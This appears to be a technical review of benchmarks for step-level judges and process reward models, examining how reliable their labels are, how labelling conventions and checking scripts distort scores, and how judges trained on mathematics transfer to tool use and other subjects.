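Both successful and failed runs contain a mix of correct and wrong steps. In AgentProcessBench, between 3.8 and 14.0 per cent of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the task collection, and between 25.5 and 64.3 per cent of the steps in failed runs were correct.

A run can even fail when the agent makes no mistake. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page before it can add the product to the cart. Their judge gives such a run full marks for process but records the outcome as a failure. They also try to keep an early error from lowering the scores for later, unrelated parts of the task.

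Knowing whether a run succeeded may help little in judging its individual steps. Suppose a judge gives every step in an AgentProcessBench run +1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. The published shares of good and bad steps imply roughly these accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the run's outcome to every step | 73 | 66 | 59 | 66 | 65 |
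| Always +1 | 53 | 38 | 77 | 66 | 63 |

Perfect knowledge of the outcomes would add only about 2 points to overall accuracy. It would help a great deal in HotpotQA and GAIA, where most steps in failed runs are wrong, but would lower accuracy in BFCL, where almost two thirds of such steps are correct. The best judge in the study, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking, labelled 81.6 per cent of all steps correctly, which it could not have done just by recognising which runs succeeded and which failed.

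Judges that were more accurate on outcomes still tended to be more accurate on steps. Fan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two across the 20 judges, though with so few judges the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. Some of the correlation probably reflects general ability, because the judges ranged from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-5.2. Judges with similar outcome accuracy could also differ markedly on steps, as did Llama and Qwen models that scored about 57 per cent on outcomes.

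A run-level score is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist judges, but a poor way to choose between close competitors. Wan and colleagues tested CUAJudge on CUAStepBench with two underlying models, using the same added prompt to obtain step labels. Its F1 on whole runs was similar with GPT-5-mini (68.5) and the cheaper Qwen3-VL-8B (66.7), but it found 30.6 per cent of the wrong steps with GPT-5-mini and only 12.6 per cent with Qwen3-VL-8B.

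## How reliable the benchmark labels are

Every score so far measures how often a judge agrees with a benchmark's labels, so a judge can lose points for a correct judgment if the label is wrong.

Some labels are mistakes, as when an expert overlooks a missing minus sign. Others reflect real ambiguity. Suppose an agent's web search finds nothing, and the agent searches again with one word changed. Under AgentProcessBench's rules, a labeller could call the second search useful because it narrows the possibilities (+1), redundant (0), or a failed action repeated without a real change of strategy (−1). A label can also be right by one benchmark's conventions and wrong by another's. Adding labellers reduces mistakes and exposes ambiguity, but it doesn't resolve differences between benchmarks' conventions, because people trained on the same rules will agree on them.

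### One step, several conventions

The conventions differ mainly in how they treat sound steps that come after a mistake. AgentProcessBench counts them as wrong if they depend on the mistake. In LeanPRM's proofs, every step after the first error counts as wrong. PRMBench counts only steps that are faulty in themselves as wrong. Rosset and colleagues designed their scoring so that one early error does not lower the marks for everything after it. CUARewardBench instead labels each action by whether it made success more likely.

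The labelling convention can affect scores more than the choice of judge. On average, PRMBench's solutions have 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first error comes at step 7.8. If every step from the first error onwards counted as wrong, there would be about 6.6 wrong steps per solution. Measured against PRMBench's labels, a judge that applied this convention perfectly would get an F1 of about 48 on the wrong steps and 75 on the correct ones. Its PRMScore would be roughly 62, lower than the 66.8 scored by GPT-4o, which makes many real mistakes.

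*LeanPRM* avoids this problem by scoring judges on PRMBench only for the first error. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 47 and 49 per cent. One reason may be PRMBench's convention of treating redundancy and circularity as flaws. These are the planted flaws in about a quarter of its items, but the *LeanPRM* judges had to label steps only as correct or incorrect.

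### Agreement and luck

The usual evidence for good labels is that independent labellers agree. Fan and colleagues had two experts label each AgentProcessBench run, and the experts gave the same label to 89.1 per cent of steps. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who both answer +1 most of the time will often match without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

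Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by luck, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, from which the luck term follows:

pₑ = (0.891 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) ≈ 0.53

The labellers would have agreed on about 53 per cent of steps by chance. They achieved 36 of the remaining 47 percentage points, or 77 per cent. The mix of labels gives a similar estimate of chance agreement. About 63 per cent of steps are good, 5 per cent neutral and 32 per cent bad, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 0.63² + 0.05² + 0.32² ≈ 50 per cent of the time.

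Raw agreement can be misleading when most items have the same label. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how computer-using agents recover from errors, had two people judge whether runs by three agents had completed their tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Raw agreement (%) | Kappa | Agreement by luck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2 | 0.77 | 53 |
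| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7 | 0.88 | 81 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6 | 0.86 | 90 |

The labellers agreed most often on OpenCUA-72B, but their kappa was higher for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. For OpenCUA-72B, that chance agreement was 90 per cent, which implies that about 95 per cent of its runs received one particular verdict. Even a high kappa shows only that labellers are consistent, since they may all have missed the same error.

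### Labels from people

ProcessBench has the strictest procedure. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added a fourth and a fifth if necessary, until three named the same step. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. The experts tended to hesitate when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team also gave them reference solutions but told them to still check each step. The team discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions.

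The table shows how often the first three experts agreed at once, as a percentage of the solutions that the team kept.

| Collection | Flawed solutions | Flawless solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 95.9 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 85.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 80.1 |

Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 26.6 per cent needed all five experts, meaning two of the five disagreed with the final label. The first three experts agreed on fewer than half of all the solutions they examined, including the discarded ones.

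The labels are probably better than these figures suggest. A solution has many steps, so experts who make independent mistakes will rarely pick the same wrong step. They are much more likely to agree on a wrong label by all missing a subtle error, since each then answers "no error". This does happen. In under 1 per cent of cases, mostly olympiad problems, the experts found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues removed those cases, but the same oversight in a solution with a correct final answer would have gone unnoticed, so ProcessBench's "no error" labels are the least reliable.

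Sun and colleagues used three labellers per solution for LSR-Ben. When the three disagreed, each saw the others' answers and reasons and could either accept them or write a rebuttal. After a second round, the team kept any label with a majority and discarded the rest. It discarded about 15 per cent of the solutions, including those with a wrong final answer but no marked error.

The published share of unanimous labels in LSR-Ben is 76.4 per cent. This doesn't match the figures for its nine fields, which average about 81 per cent and range from 72.0 for mixed logic to 92.1 for inductive problems. Both the published share and the average measure agreement after discussion, so neither can be compared with the ProcessBench figures, which are based on independent first answers. Discussion may have led some labellers to the right answer and others to give in to a confident colleague.

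For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues showed the labellers official solutions and suggestions from three language models, because early trials with GAIA and τ²-Bench had produced too much disagreement. This risks anchoring, where people drift towards an answer they have already seen. To test for it, the team had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the models' suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06 per cent of steps, which gives a kappa of about 0.66 if chance agreement stayed at 53 per cent.

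Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. They note that the final labels match each of the three models on only 66.9 to 72.1 per cent of steps, so the labellers didn't copy any of them. The suggestions may still have had a smaller influence. The drop in agreement from 89.1 to 84.06 per cent can't measure that influence, because the first figure compares two labellers and the second compares a new group with labels settled by discussion.

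Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking matched the labels on 81.6 per cent of steps, 2 or 3 points less than a new group of trained people who relabelled steps without suggestions. The comparison is rough because the samples differ. A judge that scored 90 on this benchmark would agree with the labels more often than those people did.

There is less evidence that AgentRewardBench's labels are reliable. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label the runs, but a second expert labelled only GPT-4o's runs on WebArena. In 89.3 per cent of those runs, the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded. GPT-4o succeeded in about 42 per cent of its WebArena tasks, so chance alone would produce roughly 51 per cent agreement, and kappa would be about 0.78. That is respectable, but it covers only one agent, one of five collections and one of three questions.

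Double labelling takes a lot of human work, which helps to explain why there isn't more of it. For *OSReward*, three labels per run, a review of the labels and a second check of the hardest cases took about 800 hours.

Independent audits are rarer still, and none of these benchmarks seems to have a corrected version. In the only outside check, Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs labelled as successes and judged 8 of them to be failures. With so few runs, the true share of failures among runs labelled as successes could be anywhere from about 14 to 44 per cent. Some of the eight disagreements may also reflect different definitions of success. Rosset and colleagues almost always fail a run with a significant unrequested side effect, such as an extra purchase, while AgentRewardBench records side effects separately from success.

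If 8 in 30 is typical, a judge that applied Rosset and colleagues' standard perfectly would accept only about 73 per cent of the runs that AgentRewardBench labels successful. The late-2026 judges that Subramanian tested with ordinary prompts had recalls of 35 to 65 per cent. These judges look too strict, but they may have been right to reject some of the runs labelled successful.

### What happens when a team discards disputed cases

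Discarding disputed solutions removes ambiguous cases, which have no right answer to test a judge against. It also removes cases that have a right answer but are hard to judge, and these are common when judges are used in practice.

Suppose a judge is right on 85 per cent of the solutions that experts agree on and 55 per cent of those they disagree on. If experts disagree on 30 per cent of the solutions, its accuracy on the full set is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 55 = 76 per cent. On a benchmark that leaves out the disputed solutions, it would score 85 per cent.

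The discards matter when comparing mathematics with other fields. ProcessBench may be easier than LSR-Ben partly because about 30 per cent of its solutions were discarded, compared with about 15 per cent for LSR-Ben. If Sun and colleagues had discarded another 15 of every 100 LSR-Ben solutions, taken evenly from flawed and flawless ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had failed on all of them, its average would have risen from 26.5 to 26.5 × 85/70 ≈ 32. The difference in discards can therefore explain at most about 6 points of the judge's 47-point drop from ProcessBench to LSR-Ben.

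Fan et al. and Lù et al. had their labellers discuss disputed cases until they reached an answer. Their benchmarks therefore keep more of the hard cases but have less certain labels.

### Labels from models and proof checkers

PRMBench's labels are based on errors that GPT-4o planted in the solutions. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items to see whether each altered solution was plausible, actually wrong and in the right category, and over 92 per cent passed. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, up to 500 of its 6,216 items may be defective. The volunteers assessed each alteration as a whole, which is less demanding than checking every step label.

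In the PRMBench cosine problem discussed earlier, the labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the item's own explanation places the error in steps 8 to 13. Steps 8 to 11 introduce the sum formula and apply it correctly but needlessly. The first false calculation is in step 12, which replaces 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8), about 1.31, with √2. Step 15 is labelled wrong; it gives the correct final answer, 1/8, but doesn't justify it. A judge that named step 12 as the first error would get no credit, even though that step contains the first false statement in the solution.

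VersaPRM's labels were used only for training, but they are a useful test of labelling by a language model. Zeng and colleagues checked three solutions to each of 30 questions by hand. They agreed with the model on 83 per cent of the solutions it had marked as error-free and 70 per cent of those it had marked as containing an error. Weighted by the number of solutions of each kind, these figures suggest that about 75 per cent of the training set is correctly labelled. The researchers cite an estimate of around 80 per cent for PRM800K, whose labels came from people.

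When Zeng and colleagues withheld the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the model, agreement fell from 83 to 7 per cent on the solutions it had originally passed, and from 70 to 62 per cent on the others. The model apparently began finding fault with nearly everything. Because they removed both together, it is unclear which mattered more.

Even in mathematics, labels from a formal proof checker can be wrong. *LeanPRM* pairs each sentence of a proof with a line of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and treats the first line that fails as the first error, but code can fail when the mathematics is sound. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 looked for errors in 47 proofs labelled incorrect and found none in 20 of them.

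*LeanPRM* then removed all proofs whose first failure seemed to lie in the code. In the two largest remaining categories, the auditor still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The auditor is itself a language model and may have missed errors, but *LeanPRM* accepts that most of these steps are probably correct. "Correct" labels are far more reliable; the auditor disputed only 1 of 52. For 26 of the 200 proofs in the benchmark that accompanies the dataset, all four frontier models gave a different label from the benchmark's. These proofs may be very hard or wrongly labelled. If all 26 labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score 87 per cent.

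### Scripts that fail good runs

Many agent tasks come with a script that checks whether a run succeeded, for example by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one. A script is consistent and inexpensive to run, but whoever writes it has to foresee every acceptable result. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the script accepted only the name by itself.

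Lù and colleagues compared such scripts with their experts. When a script passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8 per cent of the time, a higher rate than for any language-model judge they tested. But the scripts passed only 55.9 per cent of the runs that the experts considered successful. If Rosset and colleagues are right that about a quarter of those runs actually failed, the scripts' true recall could be as high as 76 per cent.

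The scripts also treated agents differently. These are the numbers of successful runs in VisualWebArena, WebArena and WorkArena++ combined, calculated from the published percentages. Each agent attempted 257 tasks.

| Agent | Successes according to experts | Successes according to scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58 | 49 |

The experts scored GPT-4o well above Qwen2.5-VL, but the scripts scored it lower. Under the scripts, GPT-4o lost half its successes and Qwen lost only about a sixth. GPT-4o may have wrapped its answers in sentences more often, as in the Acadia case, but Lù and colleagues don't break the rejections down by agent. Although OSWorld supplies scripts for its tasks, Lin and colleagues had people label the desktop runs in *CUARewardBench* for accuracy.

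Scripts can also affect step labels. Li and colleagues drew the BFCL and ToolSandbox items of ToolPRMBench from runs that those two collections' success measures had marked as failed. If a measure wrongly fails a good run, the model that looks for the first wrong step has to pick one in a run that has no errors.

### Why do GPT-5 and Claude fail on BFCL?

Before releasing ToolPRMBench, Li and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku to check whether the action labeled right in each item was better than the one labeled wrong. They kept an item if all three votes were yes and dropped it if all three were no. People checked some of the items with mixed votes. In a random sample of 100 verified items, human judgment agreed with the result on 96.

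Two of the three filtering models were also tested on the benchmark. GPT-5 chose the right action in 49 of the 111 BFCL items (44.1 per cent) and Claude-4.5-haiku in 51 (45.9 per cent), both within the range expected from guessing. If these models had approved every item during filtering and judged consistently, they would have scored close to 100 per cent.

The mixed votes may be part of the answer, because BFCL could contain many items on which GPT-5 or Claude voted no. Li and colleagues don't publish the votes.

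The wording of the question may also matter. In the filter, the models had to confirm that a named action was better, which encourages agreement. In the test, they saw two actions in random order, with no indication of which was supposed to be better. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked to confirm would approve bad items in the filter and later be marked wrong on them in the test.

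The right action may also depend on information or rules that the judges lack. The model that wrote the corrected BFCL actions was given a reference answer and the results of running the code, while a judge gets only the tool descriptions, the history and the two actions. Fan and colleagues also describe a BFCL rule that ends a round as soon as the agent replies without calling a tool. A judge without this information might favor an agent that stops to ask a sensible question.

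Alternatively, the labels could be wrong, because the success measure marked good runs as failures or because the labelling model put the error in the wrong place. The human check is evidence against widespread mislabelling. BFCL supplies about 36 per cent of the benchmark, so if slightly more than half of BFCL's labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 benchmark items should have contained about 20 errors, but the check found 4. This argument depends on the check being reliable, and Li and colleagues do not say whether the checkers knew the proposed answer.

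One result shows that the BFCL labels at least follow a pattern that a model can learn. Qwen3-4B scored 30.1 per cent on the subset, while a version that Li and colleagues trained partly on other BFCL items scored 86.4 per cent. This does not establish that the labels identify the right actions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, warns that when label errors are common and all lean the same way, a model trained on the labels learns the errors and becomes confident in them.

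The evidence doesn't favour any one of these explanations, and several could be true at once. Seeing the three models' votes on each item would help distinguish them, as would having people relabel the 111 items without knowing the intended answer. Until then, a judge's BFCL score on ToolPRMBench is weak evidence of its quality.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Take a benchmark with two options per item, in which a share e of the labels is wrong. A judge whose true accuracy is t matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, its score is

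t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + t(1 − 2e)

If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90. A judge with a true accuracy of 80 per cent scores 74, and one with 76 per cent scores 70.8, so a real gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.2. Label errors also limit first-error F1. If 10 per cent of the flawed solutions have the wrong step marked and 5 per cent of the solutions labelled flawless contain an error, a perfect judge scores 2 × 0.90 × 0.95 / 1.85, or 92.4.

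Label errors can even reverse the ranking of two judges if one matches the wrong labels more often than the other. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 (5 per cent) have the wrong label. Judge A scores 800 and judge B scores 780, but A matched the wrong label on 35 of the 50 bad items and B on only 15. After the labels are corrected, A loses 35 points and gains 15, which leaves it with 780, while B loses 15 and gains 35, which brings it to 800.

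The score gap needed to rank two models reliably depends on the benchmark. *SALUS* (2026) examined benchmarks in which models translate questions into database queries. It estimates that about 37 per cent of the items in BIRD, a popular one, contain labelling errors, and finds that models scoring within 5.09 points of each other on BIRD can't be reliably ranked. Nobody has worked out such a threshold for the step-level benchmarks.

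Wrong labels become a bigger problem as judges improve. If 100 solutions are labelled flawless but 10 contain a subtle mistake that all the experts missed, a judge that accepts every solution scores 100 per cent, while one that rejects only those 10 scores 90 per cent.

Wrong labels may also be limiting scores on ProcessBench. In the *LeanPRM* tests, the three Claude models scored between 84.5 and 84.9, although they differ in general ability, and all three were below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. Wrong labels can't be the only cause, since o1-mini scored higher on the same benchmark. The o1-mini result also comes from a different study, which used different prompts. Someone would have to check the solutions on which the newest models disagree with the experts to find out who is right.

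## Why judges trained on mathematics lose accuracy elsewhere, and what helps

Faulty labels can't explain most of the accuracy that math-trained judges lose outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 47 points lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 20 points lower against the same labels.

The judges' training is a likelier cause, and it could reduce their accuracy in five main ways. The judges may lack knowledge of other subjects, or may handle unfamiliar text poorly, such as tool calls and the data they return. The cut-off between good and bad steps may suit only mathematics. Many PRMs learned from rollout labels, which depend on the model that completes the solution. Finally, the judges may have learned a definition of error that doesn't allow for exploration or account for the state of the environment. Researchers have directly tested only the effect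 of rollout labels, and only within mathematics. The evidence for the other four is indirect.

### Missing knowledge and unfamiliar text

A judge that hasn't learned Graham's law can't spot a wrong version of it, and the PRMs tested on LSR-Ben missed knowledge errors more often than any other type. The choice of base model also seems to matter. Pisano and Navigli trained two judges on PRM800K's human labels, one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and one from Llama-3.1-8B, a general model. On MR-Ben, the Qwen judge scored 8 points higher in mathematics, but the Llama judge scored 3 points higher in biology and about the same in medicine. When the training also included planning puzzles, the Llama judge led by 9.5 points in biology and 5.5 in medicine. A general model has probably learned more about both subjects.

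Missing knowledge can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, though. The puzzles contain no biology or medicine, yet they improved every judge's scores in both. The Llama judge's biology score, for instance, rose from 25.0 to 36.6. The judges must have been overlooking errors that they already knew enough to catch. A direct test would be to give a judge the relevant facts along with the solution and measure how far its score recovers.

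Unfamiliar text can lower accuracy even when the subject stays the same. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with an ordinary reward model, which rates whole answers. It was right 72.3 per cent of the time on familiar material, 70.3 per cent after the researchers translated the questions into other languages, and 65.7 per cent after they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. The last figure is hard to interpret because random words damage an answer's content as well as its style.

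PRMs also respond to features unrelated to correctness, such as length. *CoLD* (2025) describes a correction for length bias that improved VersaPRM's accuracy in subjects as different as chemistry and philosophy. A tool call is usually much shorter than a paragraph of algebra, so a judge with a length bias could easily misjudge it, though this is a guess. Researchers could test it by rewriting an agent's run as ordinary prose, without changing what happens, and checking whether the judge's accuracy improves.

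### Cut-offs set on mathematics

A PRM that scores steps one at a time needs a scale that stays consistent across subjects. If a sound step typically gets 0.9 in algebra but 0.4 in biology, a cut-off of 0.5 works in algebra but rejects nearly every step in biology. Liu and colleagues consider this the main weakness of judges that score each answer separately.

One comparison suggests the scale used to label steps matters a good deal. ProcessBench's human-trained PRM learned to classify steps as good or bad, with neutral steps counted as good. Pisano and Navigli trained the same base model on the same dataset, but kept the neutral label and had the model predict a graded score. On planning puzzles, the share of errors located rose from 0.8 to 39.7 per cent, while the share of flawless solutions accepted fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent. On the non-mathematical parts of MR-Ben, the average F1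 rose from 21.4 to 27.6. A shift in scores relative to the cut-off would produce this pattern, but the neutral labels may also have taught the judge something new.

Math-trained PRMs did badly on VersaPRM's voting test and ToolPRMBench, which only compare scores with each other, so poor cut-offs can't explain those results. On LSR-Ben, the weakest Llemma PRM scored close to chance even with a cut-off fitted to each field.

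### Rollout labels

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much rollout labels depend on the model that completes the solutions. They used seven models from the Qwen2.5 families to label the same human-marked steps. The labels matched the human ones on 61.0 to 66.5 per cent of steps, and their F1 ranged from 52.1 to 69.8. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters produced the labels with the highest F1, while a general model with 32 billion reached only 54.9. A more capable model can produce worse labels because it more often recovers from a wrong step and reaches the right answer, which causes the step to be labelled correct.

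Xie and colleagues therefore had a second model read each successful continuation. If the continuation had openly corrected the step in question, they no longer counted it as a success for that step. A PRM trained on the original labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench, and one trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3. The score rose to 57.4 when they also retrained the PRM several times, replacing a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two differed widely. All three PRMs were trained on the same 128,000 solutions, so the labels affect how well a judge does in mathematics.

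It is uncertain whether rollout labels also make a judge transfer less well. Pisano and Navigli trained two judges from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and the other on PRM800K's human labels. On MR-Ben, the judge trained on rollout labels scored 25.8 in mathematics and 4.6 elsewhere, compared with 47.5 and 27.6 for the one trained on human labels. The two datasets contain different problems and solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference between the judges. The judge trained on human labels also lost about 20 points outside mathematics, which rollout labels can't explain.

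### Exploration, recovery and the state of the environment

As in the booking run, an agent's step can be wrong because of the state of the environment, even when its logic is sound. In one run from Fan and colleagues, the agent accepts a customer's claim without checking it with a tool. Judges trained on mathematics were given no examples of such mistakes, or of the trial and error that agents need to learn the limits of their tools.

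This explanation is plausible but untested. A fair test would be to train one judge on agents' runs with a neutral label and another on the same runs without that label, then compare the two on new tasks.

There is better evidence that judging step by step becomes harder outside mathematics, even for judges trained on other subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compares process and outcome judges under the same conditions, testing a version of each that outputs only a score and a version that writes out its reasoning. In mathematics, the score-only process judge beat the score-only outcome judge. Across the fourteen subjects of MMLU-Pro, these two were level, and the outcome judge that wrote out its reasoning did best overall. All four judges had been trained on these subjects, so their weaknesses did not come from training only on mathematics.

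The paper gives two reasons. The first is that harder problems tend to have longer solutions, which give a process judge more chances to raise a false alarm, and a judge that stops at the first mistake can't give credit for a later correction. The second is noise in the labels, which a language model produced in these subjects. When the researchers simulated wrong labels in mathematics, the score-only process judge did much worse, while the reasoning outcome judge was barely affected.

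The process judge that wrote out its reasoning was robust to the noise in mathematics but still did poorly across the fourteen subjects. The researchers attribute this to how they filtered its training data. They kept a written critique only if its verdicts matched the labels, and a critique of a long solution is less likely to match at every step. This left 94,156 critiques for the process judge and 171,780 for the outcome judge, whereas in mathematics the numbers had been almost equal.

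### Training on the new field

The obvious remedy is to train a judge on examples from the field where it will be used, as Zeng and colleagues did with VersaPRM. The examples might not need step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports that Qwen3-4B, tested on VersaPRM's multi-subject data, reached a first-error F1 of 49.5 after training on step labels and 46.0 after training only on final answers. Both versions located about three quarters of the errors but accepted only about a third of the flawless solutions, so neither is ready for use without supervision.

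For tool use, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways to choose the better of two actions:

- ToolPRM-Base learned to output only the number of the better action.
- ToolPRM-CoT learned to write out its reasoning first, by imitating explanations from a larger model, GPT-5-mini.
- ToolPRM-GRPO learned by reinforcement. It wrote several explanations and choices for each case, and got a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

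All three judges were trained on 70 per cent of the BFCL and ToolSandbox items in ToolPRMBench. They were tested on the remaining 30 per cent, along with GTA and ToolTalk, which were not used in training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | GTA (new) | ToolTalk (new) | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average of all four | Average of the new two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 | 64.9 |
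| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 | 51.6 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 | 84.9 |

ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average, 78.6, but half of that average comes from collections it had trained on, so its comparison with GPT-5 is not like-for-like. Its lead also depends on BFCL, whose labels are in doubt. Without BFCL, GPT-5 averages 84.5 and ToolPRM-GRPO 76.0.

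The two new collections, GTA and ToolTalk, are a better test of transfer. Li and colleagues report that ToolPRM-GRPO improved on the untrained model's score of 64.9 by 21.8 per cent, while ToolPRM-Base fell 20.4 per cent below it and ToolPRM-CoT 13.6 per cent. These are relative changes, so the gain is about 14 points and the losses are about 13 and 9. Most of the gain comes from GTA, where ToolPRM-GRPO got about 25 more of the 118 items right. On ToolTalk it got only about six more right, which could be chance.

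Li and colleagues conclude that the supervised versions overfitted, learning habits that work only on the training collections. Reinforcement learning may avoid this because it rewards any reasoning that leads to the right choice, whereas imitation also teaches the wording of the examples. But this evidence comes from only one base model and two new collections.

Another way to make training examples for GTA and ToolTalk is to plant wrong actions in correct runs. On GTA, training on these examples improved ToolPRM-Base and ToolPRM-GRPO by more than 22 per cent each in relative terms. On ToolTalk, it barely helped one model and slightly harmed the other.

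### Exact labels from planning puzzles

Pisano and Navigli labelled steps without people or language models by using planning puzzles. Every action in these puzzles has exact conditions and effects, so a program can work out how good the action is. One of their eleven kinds of puzzle is Sokoban, where a worker has to push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. They give each action one of five scores, illustrated here with invented examples.

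| Score | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible in the current state | Walking through a wall |
| 0.25 | Makes the goal unreachable | Pushing a box into an unmarked corner |
| 0.5 | Has to be undone | Stepping away from a box and having to step back |
| 0.75 | Possible, but not part of a best solution | Taking the long way round to a box |
| 1 | Part of a best solution | Pushing a box straight towards its square |

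At each point in a puzzle, the program picks several random actions and scores them. To score an action, it runs a planner, a search program guaranteed to find a best solution if one exists, from the state that the action leads to. The program then carries out the best action and repeats the process from the new state until it reaches the goal. A template turns each action into a sentence. Pisano and Navigli obtained 984,974 labelled steps this way without graphics processors.

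These labels depend on the state of the puzzle and separate a harmless detour from a fatal mistake, which a right-or-wrong label can't do. Pisano and Navigli added them to the training data of four judges. The table shows first-error F1 before and after.

| Judge | ProcessBench | MR-Ben, mathematics | MR-Ben, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels | 60.6 → 62.9 | 47.5 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
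| Llama-3.1-8B, human labels | 46.9 → 49.3 | 39.3 → 44.4 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rollout labels | 30.4 → 44.0 | 25.8 → 43.2 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 → 73.6 | 55.5 → 56.1 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

The reported average relative improvement on ProcessBench is 13.4 per cent. Most of it comes from the rollout-trained judge, which improved by 45 per cent, while the other three improved by 5 per cent or less.

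Outside mathematics, every judge gained between 4 and 14 points, but the gap between mathematics and the other subjects did not shrink consistently. It narrowed from 13 to 9 points for the Llama judge and from 27 to 24 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, stayed at 20 for the human-trained Qwen judge, and widened from 21 to 25 for the rollout-trained one. Training on the puzzles seems to improve judges in general rather than specifically help them transfer to other subjects. The main comparison doesn't include a judge trained on an equal amount of extra mathematics, so some of the benefit may come from having more training data.

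The judges learned planning well. On a kind of puzzle held back from training, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score rose from 17.3 to 90.3. Only a little of this skill carried over to medicine, where its score rose from 23.5 to 26.7.

Formal puzzles alone are a poor way to train a judge for other fields. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM trained on computer-generated symbolic reasoning and tested on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark. With 20,000 training examples, its average score rose from 4.1 to 19.2, which is not much better than the 13 expected from uniform guessing. Judges evidently lose accuracy when they move into mathematics as well as when they move out of it.

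### GPRM and the critical error in an agent's run

GPRM, the judge from Zhang and colleagues that reads later steps before rating the current one, was trained only on mathematics but also did well on agents' runs. It checks whether each step fits what came before, whether later steps make sensible use of it, whether it serves the original task, and whether it is valid in itself. Its first round of training used 80,000 solutions with planted errors, and its second used about 20,000 hard cases from PRM800K.

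Reading the later steps greatly improves the judge's score. After the first round, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.3 without the later steps and 61.1 without its own verdicts on earlier steps.

AgentErrorBench contains runs by agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), shopping online (WebShop) and answering research questions (GAIA). The judge has to name the earliest critical error. In a harder version, it also has to name the part of the agent that caused it.

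| Judge | Right step (%) | Right step and part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted directly | 28.0 | 10.0 |
| AgentDebug, a debugging method that uses GPT-4.1 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| GPRM-4B | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| GPRM-14B | 54.0 | 39.0 |

The GPT-4.1 percentages suggest a set of about 200 runs, so each average would have a margin of error of about 7 points. GPRM-4B's 2-point lead over AgentDebug is therefore too small to be meaningful, while GPRM-14B's 9-point lead is probably real.

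GPRM's success is harder to explain. The comparison includes no other PRM, and it doesn't test Qwen3, the model family behind GPRM, without the training in mathematics. Qwen3 might have done well with the same four checks alone. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by late 2026, so the result doesn't show that GPRM would beat a current one.

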